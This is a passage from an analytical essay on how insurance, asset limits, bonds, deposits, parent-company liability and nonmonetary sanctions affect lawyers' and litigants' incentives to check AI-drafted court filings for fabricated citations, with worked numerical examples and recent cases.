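An exclusion restores the firm's full incentive to check if the firm knows about it, but many firms may not. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not reviewed their cover. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured may skip the check and then have to pay the full cost of any error.

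Broad AI exclusions can also discourage the candor that courts reward, because a lawyer who admits using AI may lose coverage that they might have kept by blaming a clerical error.

Some British insurers, by contrast, are stating expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Specialized AI policies also exist, but most companies have not bought one, says Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

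Little public information exists about what these policies require of buyers. Cyber insurance may be a guide, since some insurers cover only companies that use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that hijack a model. An insurer might also require a law firm to check citations before every filing.

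### Would malpractice insurance pay a sanction?

A lawyer's malpractice policy mainly covers claims by clients and commonly excludes fines and sanctions, although the wording varies. An award of the opponent's fees is harder to classify because it compensates the opponent for a loss, but a court may also have imposed it as a sanction for misconduct. In a case like *Couvrette*, the lawyers would probably have to pay the $15,500 in fines themselves, while coverage of the $94,704 in fees could depend on how the policy defines a sanction. Nobody seems to have counted how many policies would cover such an award.

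Insurance is even less likely to cover payments that exceed the loss. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new ISO exclusion for "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages" in general liability policies, and Shavell notes that American law may also forbid insurance against punitive damages. If malpractice insurers and courts treated a multiplied payment the same way, a firm that owed $100,000 for a $10,000 loss would have to pay at least $90,000 itself.

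People without lawyers generally have no insurance that covers defective court filings. Moral hazard is therefore not much of a concern for them, but insurance also can't protect them from a ruinous penalty.

### A proposal to insure AI legal services

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) proposes insuring companies that offer AI legal help, so that their users receive compensation for bad advice. The proposal was written for a 2024 workshop, before most of the known sanctions for fabricated citations.

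Under Amir and colleagues' plan, insurers would set acceptable error rates for different tasks, such as legal research and document review. They would monitor each service through automated audits, random samples and user complaints, and charge less for services that made fewer errors. If an error led a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 claim, the insurer could compensate the user in full and charge the company a $1,000 deductible. Cover would start with simple mistakes, such as missed deadlines, and expand as insurers gained experience. Amir and colleagues point to cyber insurers that scan customers' systems for weaknesses. One of these insurers threatens to double the premium for customers who insist on using notoriously insecure software.

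The plan's main advantage is that insurers would have to monitor only a few companies instead of thousands of users. An insurer could run the same drafting prompts through each version of a tool and count the invented citations, as Liu and colleagues did with ChatGPT. It could raise the premium when a new version performed worse, before most of the resulting errors reached a court.

The premium would have to provide most of the incentive, because a $1,000 deductible is a weak one. The $20 database search from an earlier example halves the number of faulty briefs. It would save a developer $25 per brief in deductibles if the developer paid one for every faulty brief, but only $2.50 if it paid one for every ten.

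The plan also leaves out third parties. It compensates the user whose case fails but not the opponent who spent hours looking for court decisions the AI had invented. An insurer could cover those hours too, though users who expected the policy to pay might then check less. The insurer could limit this risk by paying only if the user had opened every cited case before filing.

### When to make a payment uninsurable

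Lawmakers could instead forbid insurance for some payments. In Shavell's analysis, a ban makes little sense if payments are large enough to make up for undetected errors and those who owe them can pay. In the worked example, a firm and its insurer that together face a $100,000 payment per order bear the whole $500 expected loss from an unchecked brief. They therefore have good reason to agree on terms that preserve the check, and a ban would only leave careful firms with more risk.

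Most real sanctions are much smaller, so even an insurer that could see exactly how careful its policyholders are would have too little reason to insist on care. If it can't tell who checks, insurance removes whatever incentive the sanction provided. Shavell concludes that banning insurance may then be worthwhile, if the benefit of the extra care outweighs the burden of the added risk on policyholders.

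Suppose the payment is $40,000. A $150 check reduces an uninsured firm's expected payment by $180, so the firm checks. If it buys full insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on whether it checks, it stops checking, and other people's expected loss rises by $450 per brief. Banning insurance would keep the firm checking, but a careful lawyer working alone might not be able to pay a rare $40,000 bill. A ban also wouldn't make firms check when the payment is too small to begin with, such as the $2,000 fine in *Ringo*.

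Lawmakers could also make only part of a payment uninsurable. If a firm owed $100,000 but could insure everything above the first $40,000, the check would still save it at least $180, and it could lose at most $40,000. Lawmakers could instead allow insurance for the opponent's compensation but not for the fine. With $10,000 in compensation and a $90,000 fine, the check would save the firm at least $405. The opponent would be more likely to get paid, but the fine could still ruin a small firm.

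Uninsurable payments have two other drawbacks. Insurers stand to lose less, so they have less reason to audit. A law firm can also undo a ban on insurance by repaying its lawyers' fines, which protects them much as insurance would. A court could forbid such repayment, but the firm would then have less reason to supervise its lawyers.

If lawmakers want insurers to cover the opponent's compensation, they should state this in the law, and judges should list the compensation separately from any fine. Otherwise, an insurer might refuse to pay it because the policy excludes sanctions, and the opponent would have to collect from the lawyer.

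## Dealing with payers who cannot pay

Collecting from a lawyer or litigant works only if they have money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how being judgment-proof, or unable to pay what a court orders, affects the care people take, the risks they run and the insurance they buy.

### What someone with $20,000 has to lose

People treat any liability above their assets as if it were equal to their assets. In Shavell's example, someone who has $30,000 views a $100,000 bill exactly like a $30,000 one. Suppose again that one in ten faulty briefs leads to a $100,000 order under strict liability. What a firm saves by making the $150 check then depends on how much it can pay:

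| Most the firm can pay | What the check saves it per brief | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $9 | No |
| $20,000 | $90 | No |
| $33,333 | $150 | Just |
| $100,000 | $450 | Yes |

Catching more errors would change these figures, but raising the order to $200,000 would not. The firm with $20,000 would make the $150 check if one in six faulty briefs led to an order, and a firm with $5,000 would make it if two in three did. A firm with less than $3,333 would skip the check even if courts caught every fabrication.

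The problem is milder for people who earn less. Someone who earns $12.50 an hour gives up $25 by spending two hours looking up citations, so when courts catch one error in ten, the effort is worthwhile if at least $5,600 is at stake. The problem is also slightly milder under negligence, where a firm needs $30,000 at stake instead of $33,333.

A firm with $20,000 also uses AI too freely. If it doesn't check, it expects to pay $100 per brief, although each brief costs other people $500 on average. It also has little reason to insure. Full cover would cost at least $500 per unchecked brief, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses its opponents would otherwise bear. Shavell concludes that even people who dislike risk may rationally go without insurance if they have few assets.

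Loser-pays rules are also weaker against plaintiffs who cannot pay. The AI-drafted claim with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 was worth −$43,450 under the English rule, which was enough to deter a plaintiff who could pay the defendant's $50,000 in costs. A plaintiff who could never pay them risks only the $1,000 spent on the suit, which a win would recover. The claim is worth $4,050 to that plaintiff, slightly more than under the American rule. The defendant would still expect to lose about $55,000 at trial, so it has as much reason to settle as under the American rule.

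In this case, a plaintiff with only another $4,300 to lose would no longer gain from filing. The English rule therefore fails to deter people who have almost nothing, but it can deter people with modest savings from filing much better claims. This fits Di Pietro and colleagues' finding that Alaska's rule affected people of moderate means more than others.

### Small fines and unpaid awards

About 59% of the American decisions in Charlotin's database, 885 of 1,492, involve people without lawyers. People without lawyers are not all poor. Roy Pearson, who sued his dry cleaners for $54 million, was an administrative judge. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, only about 27% of the complaints that looked AI-generated came from people with a fee waiver.

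Judges seldom make self-represented people pay, whether or not they can afford to. In an early-2026 version of the database, Charlotin listed 25 American decisions about self-represented people from 9 to 23 January. Sixteen ended in a warning and only two in an order to pay. But only one of the 19 American decisions about lawyers (including one prosecutor) in the same period led to a payment, so poverty is not the only reason payments are rare.

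Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a self-represented man did have to pay. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, was suing a school district. He asked the court to punish the district's lawyers for false statements, but his AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases. The defense asked for $7,000 for the time it had spent on the motion. In March 2026, a magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500 and warned of a harsher sanction next time. He tried to have the fine overturned and failed.

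Brownfield had already taken an $1,800 course on AI hallucinations and ethics, so the $500 sanction may not reflect what he could afford. Judges have to weigh sanctions against people's access to the courts, and this judge may have been lenient. But if self-represented people expect to pay no more than $500, checking saves them at most $22.50 per filing, less than two hours' pay at $12.50 an hour, even if courts catch every fabrication.

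Lawyers can be hard to collect from too. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case, Steven Feldman filed a motion with false citations for his client, Affable. When the judge demanded an explanation, Feldman's response contained another false citation, and a later brief contained more. In February 2026, the judge awarded the opponent its fees, struck the client's filings and entered a default judgment against the client, according to The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

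Eight months later, the opposing lawyers still did not have their money. Law360 reported in October that the judge ordered Feldman to pay them nearly $39,000 and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. We don't know whether he lacked the money or just avoided paying it. Either way, they had to spend more time trying to recover the cost of work they should never have had to do.

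The client, Affable, may end up paying the most. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that the court will decide what Affable owes after it resolves the case against the other defendants. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), Affable's remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer. That would be of little use if the lawyer had no assets or insurance.

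### Firms that arrange to have no assets

Some people make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how victims of New York taxi accidents in the 1990s often won in court but then found nothing to collect. Most cabs had minimal insurance. A taxi licence, or medallion, was worth about $275,000, but owners had borrowed so much against their medallions that little remained for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into many small companies with two or three medallions each. Doctors, accountants and lawyers similarly use trusts and partnerships to protect their assets.

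Che and Spier explain the effect on safety with an example. An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from it. The owner can cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10% by being careful, but this takes effort the owner would pay $18 to avoid. If the lender gets the medallion after an accident, the victim can take only the $200. Being careful then saves the owner $20 on average, slightly more than the $18. But if the owner also borrows against the $200 and spends or hides the money, the owner has nothing left to lose and no reason to be careful.

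Che and Spier favor paying lenders first up to a fixed limit, here $300, and paying victims before any further loans. The owner would then gain nothing by borrowing more and would still have $200 to lose. If victims were paid before all lenders, lenders would charge about 11% interest to cover their risk, which would leave the owner with only $167 to lose. Being careful would then save the owner $16.70, so the owner would no longer make the effort. Making the lender also pay the rest of the victim's loss would work even worse in this example, because interest would rise to about 30% and leave the owner with only $111 to lose.

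Hardly anyone would reorganize a business to avoid a single $10,000 order. But if courts multiplied payments to make up for undetected errors, or charged a company for thousands of its users' filings, the savings could justify the trouble. For example, a company could sell AI-drafted court papers through a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, and close it when the bills arrived. A law firm can avoid payment with even less planning, because its partners can take out the profits every year.

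### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Lawmakers can require people to show that they could pay before they do anything risky. Texas did this with oil and gas producers, who have to plug old wells with cement to protect groundwater. Plugging a well costs thousands of dollars, and a small firm could go out of business and leave the job to the state. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, usually because the company had closed and had no assets.

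A law passed in 2001 made every producer provide a bond. Nearly all bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer closed and left pollution or unplugged wells behind. Insurers charged more if a firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record. A firm with five wells of average depth might pay $330 a year if the insurer considered it safe and $2,475 if not.

Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small producers but not among large ones.

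An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the requirement drove out about 6% of producers almost at once, most of them small. Firms that left in the year the requirement took effect had broken 42% more environmental rules per well than those that stayed. Among firms that closed later, the share that abandoned unplugged wells fell by about half.

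The evidence on who left is strong because firms had to comply when their annual licenses came up for renewal. Renewal dates fell throughout the year for reasons unrelated to the law, so Boomhower could compare otherwise similar firms that had to comply at different times. The evidence on pollution mainly compares the years before and after the law, so other changes may have contributed. But well blowouts fell sharply in Texas in 2001, with no similar drop in neighboring Louisiana.

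Bonds help only if they are large enough. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with the cost of plugging abandoned wells in 13 states and found them too small to cover the average cost in 11. The Texas premiums depended on a firm's finances as well as its safety record, so the requirement may have driven out some careful but poor producers.

### Deposits and compulsory insurance for litigants

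Many courts can order a plaintiff to provide *security for costs*, a deposit or bond from which the defendant can collect if the plaintiff loses. A small deposit can keep out very weak AI-drafted claims. If the plaintiff with the 5% chance of winning had to deposit $5,000, the claim would be worth −$700 instead of $4,050. An equally cheap claim with a 40% chance would still be worth $36,400.

Someone without $5,000 could not file either claim. A bond would help only partly, because an insurer that judged the plaintiff's chances correctly would have to charge at least $3,000 to guarantee the deposit for the better claim. The deposit also covers only a tenth of the defendant's $50,000 in costs, so it is better at discouraging weak suits than at compensating defendants.

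Shavell objects that asset requirements exclude people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst case. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a small chance of a loss in the millions. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Similarly, a careful AI-drafted brief costs other people only $50 on average, which most litigants could pay. If courts required $33,333 in assets to use AI, they would exclude many tenants with a sound $3,000 claim.

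*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. People with assets slightly below that amount already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does more harm than good.

Under compulsory insurance, a firm needs enough money for a premium rather than for the whole loss. If the insurer can tell who checks and sets premiums accordingly, a firm with $20,000 has as much reason to check as one with $100,000. If the insurer couldn't tell, nobody would check and everyone would pay $500 per brief. That would stop people from using AI for briefs worth less than $500 to them, but careful people would pay ten times the loss they would cause if they checked. Paying the premium also leaves people with less to lose, which can make them even less careful.

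Compulsory insurance can also exclude people who ought to go ahead, such as a plaintiff who could pay the premium out of the award but not before winning it. Shavell expects this to be less of a problem for companies, because they can often borrow against future income. Compulsory insurance is therefore more realistic for law firms than for people who go to court once in their lives. Assessing each of those people could also easily cost an insurer more than the expected loss from a single careful brief.

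A narrower rule would require a deposit only from people who had already filed a fabrication and wanted to file more papers. Judges and opponents would probably look closely at those papers. If they caught every new fake, a deposit of about $560 would be enough to justify $25 worth of checking. A person who couldn't afford the deposit could instead attach a copy of every cited case, with the quoted passages marked.

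### Charging someone who has money

Another remedy is to charge a richer party connected to whoever caused the loss, such as an employer or a parent company. Shavell expects this to reduce harm if the richer party can control the behavior of the one who caused the loss.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened when American courts removed this kind of liability. Some federal courts had made parent companies pay to clean up pollution if they had the power to control the subsidiary that caused it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had operated the polluting plant itself. This gave parents more protection in the parts of the country that didn't already have a similar rule.

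Over the next five years, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants in the affected areas, relative to plants elsewhere. Those plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment didn't clearly change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care. The effect was concentrated among financially weak subsidiaries, as expected from the judgment-proof problem, since a parent's liability matters only if its subsidiary cannot pay.

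A separate study of chemical companies also suggests that corporate structure matters. It linked each extra layer of subsidiaries to 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This evidence is weaker because companies with dirtier operations have more reason to add layers.

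The *Bestfoods* results support making law firms pay for their lawyers' fabrications, especially when a junior lawyer could not pay a large award. A firm can require a citation check much as a parent company can require cleaner equipment. But if the firm has only $20,000, adding the firm to the order achieves little.

When self-represented people cannot pay, the party that can is usually the developer, which has much less control over a user than a parent company has over a subsidiary. If developers responded to liability by stopping their models from drafting court papers, the poorest users would lose the most, because users with money could hire a lawyer instead.

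### Sanctions that need no money

Courts can also impose nonmonetary penalties. In the January decisions in Charlotin's database, one court struck a self-represented person's filings, which cited six fabricated cases. Another refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" written by ChatGPT and denied the motion it supported. In a third case, a judge recommended dismissing the suit permanently.

These sanctions can work on people with no savings because they can still lose a sound claim, which is worth money. Suppose one in ten filings with a fabrication leads to dismissal. Checking the filing costs $150 and saves someone with a 60% chance of winning $100,000 an average of $270. But it saves only $8 for someone with the same chance of winning $3,000, and $22.50 for the plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning $100,000. The threat of dismissal therefore gives people with weak or small claims little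 reason to check.

Striking a filing is less drastic, particularly if the filer can submit a corrected version. Unlike a fine, it also saves time if the judge acts early, because the opponent no longer has to answer the filing. But the opponent is still not compensated for the hours already spent, and a corrected version means more work for everyone.

A limit on further filings is more useful against people who keep filing. In the *LeTennier* foreclosure case, a woman repeatedly asked a New York court to revisit the same questions. The court barred her from making more motions on the subject without going through a special procedure and made her pay the bank's legal fees, according to Barclay Damon's *Fake Cases, Real Consequences* (2026). It imposed the limit because of the repeated motions, not because of AI errors. Unlike a penalty for fabrications, such a limit can reduce the loss caused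 by the volume of filings, even when every citation is real. But it can delay a motion that deserves to succeed, and someone at the court has to read each request for permission.

A lawyer's right to practice can be worth much more than their savings. A lawyer with $20,000 in the bank who earns $100,000 a year would lose $50,000 from a six-month suspension. If one in ten faulty briefs led to suspension, the $150 check would save the lawyer $225 on average, which is more than its price. It would save only $90 if the only threat were a fine. Suspension is a good substitute for a large fine when a lawyer has few assets but a steady income. It has much less effect on someone about to retire, and none on people without a licence.

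Judges have also removed lawyers from individual cases. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute because both sides had filed briefs with AI-created errors, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a ruling in which a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Clients bear part of the cost of removal, as Joel Rivera did in Alabama. The client in *Flycatcher* fared worse, losing the case by default judgment because of its lawyer's citations.

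Shavell makes a related point about prison, which can deter people who have no money but is expensive to impose. A fine transfers money to someone else, while the work a suspended lawyer loses benefits nobody except perhaps competitors. Courts should therefore usually take what a filer can pay first, and add a suspension or filing limit if that amount is too small to make checking worthwhile for the filer.

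None of these non-monetary sanctions repays the opponent. Some American states handle a similar problem with public funds that compensate people injured by drivers who cannot pay. Courts could set up a small fund of this kind with the fines they already collect for fabricated citations. The fund could repay opponents for the hours they can document, or pay a fixed amount per fabricated case to avoid paying for unnecessary hours. It would not make penniless filers more careful.
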